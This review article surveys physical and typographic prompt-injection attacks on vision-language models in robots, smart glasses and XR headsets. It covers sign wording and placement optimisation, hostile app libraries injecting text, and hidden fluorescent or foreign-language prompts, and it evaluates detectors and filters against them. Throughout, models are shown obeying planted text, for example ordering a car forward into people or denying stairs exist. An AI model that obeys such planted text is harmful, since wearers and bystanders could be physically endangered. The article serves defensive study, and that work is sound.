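In this experiment the misleading passage was typed text beside the picture, whereas words on a street sign reach the model through its image encoder and may carry less weight. In the Cisco tests, GPT-4o gave harmful help for 35.6% of typed requests but only 7.7% of the same requests shown as pictures of text. For two of the other models, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, the two forms were about equally effective once the letters were legible.

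Models may also follow signs because signs are usually right. In one of the tests by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o noted that a robot car might hit something if it moved forward, then told it to go anyway, citing a sign that suggested it was safe. A model's explanation isn't a dependable account of how it reached its answer, but trusting a sign can be reasonable. Drivers follow temporary signs at roadworks every day, even when they contradict the usual road layout. But drivers can also consider who put a sign there and why, which these models mostly failed to do.

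### Choosing the words and the place

The simplest way to test readable text as an attack is to paste it over the middle of a picture. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) is designed to produce text that looks as if it belongs in the scene. The attacker knows the picture, the question and the correct answer. GPT-4o uses all three to propose a plausible wrong answer of one to three words. Another program divides the picture into numbered regions, and GPT-4o picks one close to the object that the question is about, preferably a surface that could carry writing, such as a wall or a T-shirt. GPT-4o then reviews the plan, and an image generator adds the words to the picture.

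The early experiments explain these choices. On 100 picture-and-question pairs, wrong answers worked best when they fitted both the question and the scene. In two further examples, words close to the relevant object had the strongest effect. Writing the wrong colour near a towel, for example, helped make a model misreport the towel's colour.

By the definitions used here, SceneTAP is a typographic attack but not a prompt injection, because its words suggest a false answer rather than give an order. Against GPT-4o, it raised the average rate of wrong answers from 15.8% to 33.8%. The effect varied by task, with the rate rising from 0.2% to 7.8% on simple object recognition and from 47.1% to 73.4% on questions about driving. Cao and colleagues also printed their text, placed it in four real scenes and photographed them again. The printed text misled models there too, but four chosen examples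 aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

SceneTAP designs each attack for one known picture. Someone putting up a poster doesn't have the camera's picture in advance, so Burbano and colleagues looked for signs that would work across many views of a scene. Their attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model and can test signs on it beforehand. A language model proposes short phrases, receives feedback on which ones succeeded, and proposes more until it has a list of ten. An optimiser then tries combinations of phrase and colour, focusing on the regions of the search with the most successes.

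Burbano and colleagues say the method can optimise a sign's size, font and position, but in the experiments it mainly chose words and colours. The researchers marked by hand where each sign could go. In the drone-landing task, well-chosen phrases in plain colours fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.8%. Optimised colours with a badly chosen phrase worked only 6.3% of the time.

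Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume an attacker who knows even less. This attacker can't see the user's question or try anything on the target, and knows little beyond the system's name. The aim is a sign text $t$ that works on average over all the questions $p$ that a user might ask:

$$\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x \oplus t,\, p),\, y^*)\big]$$

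Here $x \oplus t$ is the scene with the sign in it, $f_\theta$ is the model, $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how close the model's output comes to it. Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera views in a similar way when they made their printed turtle. Ling and colleagues can't compute this average without access to the target, so they use legibility as a substitute. A language model writes 100 candidate signs. A program pastes each one into $K$ test pictures at random sizes and positions, and an open model tries to read it back. The score is

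$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{b}\log p_j(x^*_b \mid x_{1:b-1})$$

where $x^*_b$ is the $b$-th piece of the sign's real text and $p_j$ is the probability that the reader gives it in picture $j$. The attacker prints the sign with the lowest score.

Ling and colleagues choose where to put the sign by using CLIP to estimate which parts of the scene attract the model's attention over several frames, and excluding spots that the attacker can't reach or may not legally use. Placement made a moderate difference, with the same sign succeeding 70%, 82% and 87% of the time in three places. The wording mattered more, and the least legible of three signs had no effect.

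Their signs carry true injections, written instructions for the model to drop its task and produce a particular word. The instructions also address the model by name. In a small trial, the researchers told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture. A general order written in the picture worked on two models, an order addressed to Nova worked on all four, and an order addressed to a different name worked on none. Commercial assistants have well-known names, but an attacker can't be sure that an assistant's system prompt uses the same name.

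### Results in simulation and with printed signs

The three teams attacked different systems and counted success differently, so the figures below show what each attack achieved and do not rank them.

| Attack | Systems attacked | Digital or simulated success | Success with printed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneTAP (Cao and colleagues) | Four VLMs answering questions about pictures | 33.8% on GPT-4o, against 15.8% without the attack | Four example scenes, no rate |
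| CHAI (Burbano and colleagues) | Drone landing, driving and vehicle-search systems; a small robot car | 71–91% on GPT-4o and 51–67% on InternVL, in scenes not used to design the signs | 88–93% on GPT-4o and 42–54% on InternVL |
| Ling and colleagues | Ten VLMs answering questions, planning and navigating; a small ground vehicle | 16–98%, depending on the model and task | 80–98% across six models |

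In the CHAI driving task, a sign could make the model order a car forward while people were crossing in front of it. In the vehicle search task, a label on an ordinary car made the system report that car as the police car it was looking for. The search task also produced the highest published result, which is 95.5% in the paper's introduction but 92.5% in its results table.

In the driving task on new scenes, InternVL gave the attacker's answer 33.1% of the time without a sign and 51.3% with one, so the sign added about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate rose from 2.1% to 81.9% on the same task. Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was easier to attack because it reads text better. If they are right, better cameras and models could make glasses more vulnerable to small or distant signs, unless developers also train the models to resist these attacks.

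For the physical test, the team placed a second robot in front of the car, so that the right command was to stop. They stuck a printed sign on or beside this obstacle and varied the lighting and positions. GPT-4o issued the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For the cases without a sign, the team removed both the sign and its support, and they reported no test with a blank sign. The mere presence of a sheet of paper is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but a blank sign would have tested this directly.

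Ling and colleagues tested distance more thoroughly, with a camera on a ground vehicle and a navigation task:

| Model | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 82% | 70% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 98% | 89% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 96% | 77% | 69% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 67% | 50% | 36% | 5% |

The printed letters became too small. Volunteers also found the text hard to read at 5 metres, rating it 2 out of 5. A bigger sign would presumably work from further away, but people would also notice it more easily. Rough ground that shook the camera reduced success to between 25% and 55%, while darkness had much less effect.

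The attack's success rate held up well at a viewing angle of 20 degrees and moderately at 45, but was between 3% and 31% at 60, so the paper is generous in calling the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint. The scoring is also generous because an attack counts as successful if the target word appears anywhere in the output. A model that quoted the sign and then refused to obey it would count as fooled. This matters less in the navigation test, where the model chose from a short list of commands.

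All of these physical results come from small tests on models released by the end of 2024. They show that plain printed text can redirect a model through a real camera at a few metres, but they don't reliably indicate how often it would redirect the newer models in current glasses.

### Robots carry out the answer, but wearers can judge it

A robot's software turns a command into movement, often with nobody checking it. In simulations by Burbano and colleagues, a drone always landed on the safer of two roofs until an attacker put a sign on the other one. It then landed on the roof with the sign in 92% of runs. With glasses, the model's answer usually goes to a person who can see the same scene. A wearer who asks about a yogurt and hears "stop" will probably ask again.

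To mislead someone wearing glasses, an attacker therefore needs a false answer that is believable and fits a question the attacker hasn't heard. A robot's task and list of commands are often fixed, which makes an effective sign much easier to write. An attacker targeting glasses might do best to put the sign where the wearer's question is predictable, such as beside a menu, a timetable or a ticket machine.

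Wearers are also least able to judge what the glasses tell them in some of the situations where glasses are most useful. A traveller who asks for a translation can't check it against the original, and a blind wearer may not know that there is a sign. If the model issues a tool call, the software may act before the wearer hears anything.

Movement helps the attacker less with glasses than with robots. Ling and colleagues recommend placing the sign on a vehicle's route, because the letters appear larger as the vehicle approaches. A pedestrian may pass the same sign at a steep angle or look away, and glasses that capture images only on request may not be capturing any at the time. Tests on glasses, such as those in *Devil in the Lens* (2026), are needed to measure how much this reduces the danger.

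Hiding all text from the model would stop these attacks. Ling and colleagues tried four defences and found that using OCR to mask every word was the strongest. Masking only certain keywords worked less well, because a hostile sign doesn't have to contain suspicious words. But masking all text would deprive robots of some useful information and remove one of the main uses of smart glasses.

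## First demonstrations on commercial glasses and headsets, 2025

In September 2025, Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues published *Evil Vizier*, which tested misleading text as an attack on commercial smart glasses. The paper describes four attacks, one on the assistant in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and three on XR software for other devices. The title compares the AI model to a trusted adviser who harms the person taking the advice.

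| System | Device | Model | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Llama family | Objects and screens in the wearer's view |
| QuestCameraKit | Meta Quest 3 headset | GPT-4o | The answer the user hears |
| XR-Objects | Android devices | Gemini 2.0 Flash | The picture the model receives |
| LLMR | Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset | GPT models | The request the model receives |

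A stranger with a printer could attempt only the first. The other three need hostile code inside the app.

### Stickers and screens in front of the Ray-Ban glasses

A researcher asked the assistant how many calories were in a pictured food. It named Keebler's pecan shortbread and answered 170. With a misleading sticker in the picture, it named Chips Ahoy!, a different brand of cookie, and answered about 200. The change of name could matter more than the difference in calories, because some people are allergic to pecans.

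The other two tests used text on a screen, which makes them physical prompt injections. In both, the researcher asked the assistant to describe the screen. One screen showed an order to stop describing the image, and the assistant replied that it couldn't describe the screen but could say "hello". The other showed a promotion, and the assistant announced a 10% sale at Sephora, the cosmetics chain, instead of describing the screen. Zhang and colleagues also gave the Sephora picture to GPT-4o through the Quest software and got nearly the same reply, so the text worked on models from two companies.

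A wearer might well notice that something was wrong in both screen tests. The calorie answer is more worrying because it sounds normal.

When Meta introduced visual questions in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the glasses captured a frame, according to UploadVR. But the feature has tended to activate by accident, so the glasses may occasionally capture a hostile sign when the wearer didn't mean to ask anything.

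### A missed spoon is not an attack

Zhang and colleagues also report two failures that involved no attacker. In one, the researcher looked at dirty dishes with a mobile phone among them and asked how to clean what was there. The assistant gave washing instructions without mentioning the phone. In the other, the researcher asked how long to microwave a bowl with a metal spoon in it. The assistant suggested one to two minutes and didn't mention the spoon. It also described the contents as soup or something similar, although the bowl held only the spoon.

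These are failures of situational safety, in which the question is harmless but the danger is in the scene. GPT-4o missed the phone too, but in the microwave test its reply included a warning to remove any spoons or metal objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Meta's assistant did worse because its Llama models are less capable, but one scene is weak evidence for that. GPT-4o's reply also began with a statement that it couldn't see specific details of the food, so the warning may have been standard microwave advice rather than a response to the spoon.

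Wearers will probably encounter hazards the model overlooks far more often than hostile stickers, so these failures may cause more harm. They need a different remedy, though, because training a model to notice objects such as spoons or a phone in the washing-up won't make it resist a hostile sticker, and filtering out hostile text won't help it notice those objects. Estimates of how often attacks on glasses work also shouldn't count these failures as successful attacks.

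### Hostile code inside the app

In the three software attacks, a developer has unknowingly added a malicious library to a legitimate app. The library does its advertised job, such as supplying 3D models, but also interferes with the AI assistant. Many XR apps run on Unity, a game engine that lets libraries share the displayed scene and much else with the rest of the app. Web browsers and phones often isolate outside code more strictly. Zhang and colleagues assume that the library can use only the functions, objects and events that the app leaves public. They also assume that it can't cancel a question once the app has sent it, so it has to change something around the question instead.

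QuestCameraKit is a collection of sample projects for connecting the Quest 3's camera to an AI model. Zhang and colleagues call it a Meta package, but their reference list credits a developer named R. Coviello, so it is probably better evidence of how outside developers build these apps than of how Meta writes its own code. The user makes a hand gesture and asks a question aloud. The app waits about a second for the hand to move out of the way, takes a picture, sends it to GPT-4o with a transcript of the question, and reads out the reply.

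The gesture that precedes a question creates a public event that any library in the app can detect. The hostile library detects it and sends GPT-4o a second query shortly after the real one. The app plays newer replies over older ones, so the user hears the false answer and takes it for the real one. In one trial, the user asked which way to go for the door, which was on the left, and heard "Opposite to the left side." In another, the user asked for a description of the view and got a long story.

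A library that can talk over the assistant could play a recording. If it queries the model instead, the false answer can refer to the actual scene, but the model may refuse. One hostile prompt was meant to make GPT-4o tell the user to do something dangerous, and GPT-4o said it couldn't assist. Zhang and colleagues reasonably count this as a successful denial of service because the user's question went unanswered, although the dangerous instruction never reached the user.

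One attack targets XR-Objects, an open-source Google system that labels objects without waiting for the user to ask a question. When its object detector finds a bottle, for example, it draws a rectangle around it. The app takes a screenshot, crops it to the rectangle and asks Gemini for details such as the name, price and calories. It then displays them in a menu attached to the bottle.

The attack works because the screenshot includes everything the app has drawn over the camera image. The hostile library drew faint instructions across the screen, which the screenshot captured and Gemini followed. One made the menu list a drink at $9,999. Others replaced the product's name, set its calories to 50, hid allergy information or described expired food as safe. Zhang and colleagues describe the text as subtle, but they didn't test how many users would notice it.

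This attack doesn't work on glasses without a display, because they draw nothing over the scene. Display glasses are vulnerable only if their software sends the model the camera image with the overlays included. Sending the raw camera frame instead would prevent the attack, but the model then couldn't answer questions about the overlays. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking the virtual parts of an image before sending it, or masking any text the app has added.

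LLMR uses several language models to write code for virtual objects on request. The user's request passes through a public text field before it reaches the model that writes the code, and a hostile library can add text to it there. A user who asked for a sphere got a cube, a sphere with a larger cube over it, or an invisible cube that blocked the user's input. Other additions deleted everything else in the scene or made the program print the user's location and motion-sensor readings. Printing the data doesn't send it to anyone, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker could attach it to an object that other users receive in a shared session.

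All of these attacks got past the Inspector, the last model in the chain. Its job is to fix code that doesn't compile, and hostile code can compile without errors. The researchers then tested GPT-5 as a dedicated detector on 14 hostile instructions and the code each one produced. GPT-5 caught 4 attacks from the instructions and 4 from the code, but 2 were the same, so it caught 6 in total.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 was trained on too little XR code. A more basic difficulty may be that instructions to delete the other objects in a scene or print the frame rate are normal when they come from the user, and GPT-5 can't tell from the text alone who wrote them. The paper reports no test on harmless requests, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

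### How far the evidence goes

*Evil Vizier* is a set of proofs of concept. Zhang and colleagues write that the sticker attacks "generally" succeed, but they give no success rates, so it is unclear how many attempts the Sephora text took. They acknowledge that they covered only four systems, each with a single user, and left human behaviour largely unexplored. The GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama models they tested all have successors now, which could be better or worse at resisting the same text.

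The paper doesn't mention reporting the attacks to Meta, Google or Microsoft, and none of them appears to have responded to it publicly. No one seems to have repeated the tests on Meta's assistant. The closest later work is *Devil in the Lens*, which used photographs taken with AI glasses to measure how often attacks with printed text succeeded.

The library attacks also make the strong assumption that the victim's app already contains hostile code. This does happen in ordinary software, and firmware flaws can give an attacker another way to run code on glasses. But such code can do a lot of damage without an AI model. A library inside a Unity app could perhaps read the user's location directly, without prompting LLMR to print it. The language model may still help the attacker avoid detection, because the harmful program doesn't exist until LLMR generates it. A developer who inspects the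 library before then will find only a few lines of text.

The paper's soundest advice for developers is to keep the events and text fields around a model private, since all three library attacks relied on public ones. Its advice to keep system prompts secret rests on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues had more trouble writing hostile prompts for QuestCameraKit, whose system prompt was private, than for XR-Objects, whose prompt was public, but the two systems also used different models and received the hostile text in different ways.

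They also recommend choosing the most capable model available. GPT-4o's better answer about the microwave supports this advice for hazards, but not for attacks. In the robot tests by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the instructions on hostile signs more often than InternVL did.

### False information on the display

On glasses with a display, a hostile app can mislead the wearer by covering a real sign or drawing a false one, without involving an AI model. A group at Duke University has worked on a defense that uses vision-language models to check what the display shows.

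In Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, the simplest attack is obstruction, such as a navigation arrow that covers a stop sign. Their detector, also called ViDDAR, receives two versions of the scene: the raw camera image and the augmented image that the user sees. A VLM looks at the raw image and names the key object, meaning the thing a person most needs to notice. Two other programs locate that object and trace its outline. The detector finds the virtual content by comparing the two images pixel by pixel, and reports an obstruction if

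$$|m_k \cap m_c| \ge \alpha\,|m_k|$$

where $m_k$ is the set of pixels that the key object occupies, $m_c$ is the set that the virtual content occupies, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. In other words, the virtual content has to cover at least a quarter of the object. ViDDAR then makes the virtual content more transparent so that the object shows through.

With GPT-4o as its VLM, ViDDAR judged 282 of 306 image pairs correctly (92.15%). Giving it the correct key object in advance raised accuracy only to 93.14%, so choosing the object caused few of the errors. GPT-4o judging the obstruction by itself scored 81.04%, which suggests that the outlines and pixel counts improve accuracy. The 92.15% figure probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, because Xiu and colleagues chose the 25% threshold after looking at the same images they tested it on. Each pair also had only one labelled key object,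 whereas a busy street has many.

Some virtual objects mislead without hiding anything important. A realistic plant on top of a smart speaker could make the speaker look like a flowerpot, so someone might water it. ViDDAR uses the VLM to check both images for whether the virtual object is well aligned with the real one, whether it looks realistic, and whether the combination gives a false impression. It raises an alarm only if all three are true. Its accuracy on 114 image pairs was 82.46%. The published precision and recall correspond to 37 of 44 misleading scenes caught and 13 false alarms among the 70 harmless ones.

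### Small changes to signs

A hostile overlay can also change a sign's meaning with a few strokes, such as a reversed "3" drawn over the 3 on an exit sign to make an 8. For *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) collected 452 pairs of raw and augmented videos, 241 of which contained an attack. Some attacks replaced information, for instance by changing a warning about traces of nuts to one about milk. Others hid a speed limit or added a false U-turn sign. The researchers filmed about two-thirds of the pairs by pointing a phone at pictures on a large monitor, and the rest through a Quest 3 in real places.

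The VIM-Sense detector runs OCR on both views and gives a VLM a prompt containing the extracted text and the two images. Following the prompt, the VLM describes the real scene, then the virtual content, then how one affects the other, and then assesses whether the result could mislead or harm someone. With GPT-4o as the VLM, the detector classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly, missing 26 attacks and raising 24 false alarms.

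The wording of the prompt affected accuracy much more than OCR did. Without OCR, accuracy was still 86.95%. When Xiu and Gorlatova changed VIM-Sense's normal prompt to describe the user as easily fooled instead of not easily fooled, the detector caught 13 more attacks, but false alarms rose from 24 to 125 and accuracy fell to 69.47%. With a short prompt that skipped the intermediate questions, accuracy was only 62.83%.

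VIM-Sense raised false alarms on 24 of 211 harmless pairs, a rate of about 11%, which could be too high for daily use. More than half of the test set was hostile. If only one overlay in a hundred were hostile, then out of 10,000 overlays VIM-Sense would catch about 89 of the 100 attacks and raise some 1,130 false alarms, or roughly 13 for every attack it caught. Most wearers would soon ignore the warnings. The false alarm rate in daily use may be lower, because the researchers designed many of the harmless examples to resemble attacks.

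VLMs can also give different answers to the same question, as Xiu and colleagues observed in ViDDAR. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (2025) proposes making the answers more consistent by keeping a graph of the scene and how it changes. A particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives, then combines the VLM's outputs over time, so a single odd answer should have less influence.

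### When the detector sees only the finished view

ViDDAR and VIM-Sense both need the raw camera image. A safety app on someone else's device may get only the finished view, with no indication of which app drew what. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well VLMs perform under that limitation. Their benchmark, ContrAR, contains 312 videos recorded on a Quest 3, half of them with virtual items that contradict each other. In one, a text label places the restroom on the right while an arrow points left. Ten people reviewed all the videos and rated their agreement with the benchmark's labels at an average of 4.66 out of 5.

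The researchers tested 11 VLMs, using either the middle frame of each video or three frames from its beginning, middle and end. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 88.14% with one frame. GPT-4.1 reached 86.54% and GPT-4o 84.62%, both with three frames. At the low end, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 53.85% with one frame, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Extra frames helped seven models and hurt four, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping from 79.81% to 71.47%. Given only the OCR text from one frame, GPT-4o scored 56.41%, so reading the labels is not enough without seeing the icons and arrows.

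GPT-5 made several kinds of mistakes. In one video, it failed to recognise a sunny-weather icon as virtual content. In another, an arrow led to a lift that was out of order, and GPT-5 inferred that the arrow must indicate a different route. It also reported a contradiction between a discount notice and a message saying that the discount had expired, although the two are compatible.

ContrAR defines an attack as a conflict between two virtual items, so an attacker could avoid this kind of detector by, for example, showing a single false arrow in an otherwise empty view. Comparing the raw and augmented views is a better way to catch this kind of attack, if the device allows it.

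### How far someone walks before the warning

A pedestrian walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers the following distances while each detector runs. The accuracy figures come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| Detector and task | Accuracy | Delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViDDAR, covered object | 92.15% | 0.53–0.96 s | 0.7–1.3 m |
| ViDDAR, misleading object | 82.46% | 9.62–12.30 s | 13.5–17.2 m |
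| VIM-Sense on a phone | 88.94% | 7.17 s | 10.0 m |
| ContrAR, GPT-5, one frame | 88.14% | 19.29 s | 27.0 m |
| ContrAR, GPT-4o, three frames | 84.62% | 7.26 s | 10.2 m |
| ContrAR, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, one frame | 58.01% | 4.14 s | 5.8 m |

Only ViDDAR's obstruction check is fast enough to help at a kerb. If a false arrow appears when the wearer is 5 metres from a junction, the wearer reaches the junction in 3.6 seconds, before any of the slower detectors returns a result. The slower detectors would be more useful for an overlay that stays in place, such as a label on a machine, which the user may look at for some time before acting.

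Xiu and colleagues measured the 533-millisecond figure on a phone that shared a campus network with a server containing three powerful graphics cards, after the VLM had already listed the key objects. A call to the VLM typically takes more than six seconds, during which a walking user covers at least 8.4 metres, and in the current version the user has to start it by hand. A wearer who met a new kind of sign would therefore have no protection for it until the list was updated.

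The detectors may themselves be vulnerable, because they rely on VLMs that read the augmented view, and the attacker controls part of that view. An overlay could include text meant to make the model report that nothing is wrong, much as the faint text in XR-Objects led Gemini to give a drink's price as $9,999. None of the three Duke studies reports an adaptive attack of this kind. ViDDAR's obstruction check is probably the hardest to fool this way, because its VLM receives only the raw image and pixel counts determine the result.

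An operating system could also restrict overlays before they appear. Arya, an earlier research system that Xiu and colleagues discuss, identified people and road signs in a simulated environment and changed or removed any virtual content that covered them. It could protect only the types of object listed in advance. However, a short fixed list might be enough for road signs and oncoming people, and would avoid the wait for a VLM.

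## Printed instructions measured through the glasses' own camera, and the filters built against them, 2026

*Evil Vizier* showed that a sticker could mislead the assistant in Meta's glasses, but it gave no success rates. In *Devil in the Lens*, published in July 2026, Yaxin Li and four colleagues in Guangzhou and Beijing measured success rates for instructions printed on paper. They placed the instructions in real rooms, photographed them with Meta's smart glasses and gave the photographs to 12 VLMs. They also tested two defences.

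### Six goals and an unknown question

The team tested six goals, each in a situation where someone might plausibly ask the glasses for help.

| Goal | What the wearer asks about | What the attacker wants the answer to be |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Slides or a whiteboard in a meeting | A fixed phrase instead of a summary |
| Navigation | The way to the exit | The opposite direction |
| Safety | Whether the path ahead is safe | A flat path, with no mention of stairs |
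| Toxic content | A textbook or other written material | An answer containing an offensive word |
| Personal bias | A person in view | A negative description |
| Event framing | A poster or public notice | Only negative opinions of the event |

The false answer about stairs is the most dangerous, because a blind wearer may have no other quick way to check.

The attacker can put text where the camera will see it, but can't touch the glasses, read the model's parameters or hear the question. Ling and colleagues also assumed a hidden question. *Devil in the Lens* adds the observation that the place suggests the question. Someone at the top of a staircase will probably ask about the stairs. The attacker therefore looks for the best sign for a type of scene $s$:

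$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q_s}\big[A(f_\theta(q,\, g(x;\pi)))\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a sign's wording, size, position and orientation, and $\Pi_s$ contains the signs that would look natural in that scene. $Q_s$ is the range of questions people are likely to ask there. The function $g$ puts the sign into the view $x$, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $A$ is 1 if the answer meets the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. The best sign succeeds on the largest share of likely questions.

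Printing and photographing every candidate instruction would take too long, so the team screened the wordings digitally. GPT-5.2 wrote candidates of at most 15 words. A program placed each one below a clean picture of the scene, asked the target model several likely questions and recorded how often the attack worked. The team then tested only the best wordings under different physical conditions. An attacker would need to query the target model many times to do this, but anyone who buys the same glasses can do so at home.

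The digital experiment used 600 pictures, 100 for each goal, from public image collections and Google searches for exit signs and stairs. The highest success rate was 96%. Wordings that scored well in screening beat lower-scoring ones from the same pool, most clearly for refusal and safety.

The scoring was stricter than in the robot tests by Ling and colleagues, who counted any appearance of the target word as a success. A navigation attack succeeded only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the printed text. This rule makes sense for glasses because a wearer who hears "a notice says the exit is on the right" can look at the notice and decide whether to trust it. However, GPT-5.2 both wrote the candidates and graded the answers, and the main text reports no check of its grades against human ones.

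### Results from the glasses' photographs

For the physical experiment, the team took more than 200 photographs, all indoors. These are the success rates for bright photographs taken within 2 metres, in per cent:

| Model | Refusal | Navigation | Safety | Bias | Framing | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 8 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 88 | 77 | 4 | 19 |
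| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31 | 77 | 100 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 54 | 0 | 92 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 42 | 96 | 62 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 0 | 62 | 54 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 31 | 69 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 27 | 8 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
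| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 4 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The safety attack worked best, with an average success rate of 49% across the models, while the toxic-content attack averaged 7%. In a third of the 72 combinations of model and goal, the attack never worked.

Larger models tended to be easier to attack. Attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 38% success across the six goals, compared with 7% for its 7B version, and attacks on GPT-4o averaged 28%, compared with 11% for GPT-4o mini. This fits what Burbano and colleagues suspected, that models that read text better are easier to attack with it. Training seems to matter too. Claude Sonnet 4 is probably much bigger than Qwen3-VL-30B, yet attacks on it averaged 15% success, compared with 35% for the Qwen model. Newer versions are not reliably safer. Gemini 3 Flash resisted every safety attack, while 88% of them succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini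 3 Flash gave the wrong exit direction more than twice as often.

The team also varied distance, light and viewing angle. This table gives the results for half of the models, averaged over the six goals and again in per cent:

| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | Bright | Dim | Front | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 61.2 | 51.8 |
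| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 46.8 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 48.2 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 23.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.8 | 21.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 7.1 |

Distance had the largest effect, while dim light and an oblique view had moderate effects. The results don't show that 2.5 metres is a safe distance, because the main text doesn't give the height of the printed letters, and larger letters would probably work from further away. Ling and colleagues reported a 91% success rate against GPT-4o at 2 metres, compared with 4.8% in this study. Differences in letter size, scoring and task probably explain most of that gap.

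The samples are also small. Nearly all the rates in the first of these two tables match whole numbers of successes out of 26, so "100%" apparently means 26 photographs out of 26. The distance figures fit samples of about 42 photographs each. The paper reports that signs placed high in the scene generally worked better than signs placed low, but those rates fit only 14 photographs per position, so one photograph would change a rate by about seven percentage points.

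The abstract gives a maximum of 60% for real-world attacks, which doesn't match the 100% rates in the results. The 60% may be a rounded average over the six goals, since attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded 61.2% of the time on photographs taken from the front, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. Quoting 60% as the worst case understates the results for refusal, navigation and safety.

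### Text the wearer can't read or can't see

An attacker would prefer a sign that the wearer doesn't understand or notice. The team tried prompts in Chinese and German, which a VLM can read but many wearers can't. The team also printed some prompts in fluorescent ink that is visible only under an ultraviolet lamp, so the attacker can choose when the words appear.

The paper concludes that the glasses' camera picks up text in fluorescent ink or a foreign language while users miss it. But its main text gives no separate success rates for the two variants and describes no test of whether people noticed them. Fluorescent ink emits visible light once the lamp is on, so a wearer looking in the right direction could see it too. Foreign text seems the more practical threat because it needs no equipment, it looks ordinary in many cities, and a traveller may point the glasses at it to get a translation.

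Attackers can also use faint lettering, which people are likely to overlook, but this makes the attack less reliable because the model often misses it too. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested digital pictures, and one version of its attack succeeded 64% of the time at the most visible setting and 18% at the least visible.

### Meta's camera without Meta's assistant

The team sent its photographs straight to the 12 models, so the results don't show how Meta's assistant would have answered. Meta's system prompt, image compression and safety filters could change the rates. Llama 4 Scout is probably the nearest stand-in, because Meta AI ran on Llama models in 2025. Scout gave the false safety answer in 69% of the photographs. Developers have since released newer versions of most of the models.

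The main text gives no error rate for the same scenes without the printed instructions. This matters for the safety goal because a VLM can miss a hazard without an attack, as Meta's assistant did with the metal spoon in the microwave. Such mistakes were probably uncommon here, since the success rates fell close to zero once the team blurred the suspicious text, but a direct comparison would have been better.

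The team acknowledges that its rooms were relatively controlled and that most of its signs were explicit and easy to notice. Any one sign would probably be less effective on a busy street, but a cleverer sign might work better than a blunt order.

### Blurring the suspicious words

The first defence, TaCo-Guard (short for Taint-Aware Counterfactual Guard), tries to remove hostile text and leave the rest. "Taint" is a computer security term for data from an untrusted source. The filter works in four steps:

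1. An OCR program called EasyOCR finds the regions of the picture that contain text.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gives each region a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a hostile instruction.
3. The filter blurs every region that scores above 0.7.
4. The VLM receives the blurred picture together with the wearer's question.

The VLM itself stays unchanged, so an app developer could add the filter to a model from another company. Averaging the published rates over the 12 models gives these results:

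| Goal | Without filter | With filter | Highest remaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 34% | 4% | 15.3%, Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Navigation | 37% | 3% | 11.5%, Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Safety | 49% | 8% | 23.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 |
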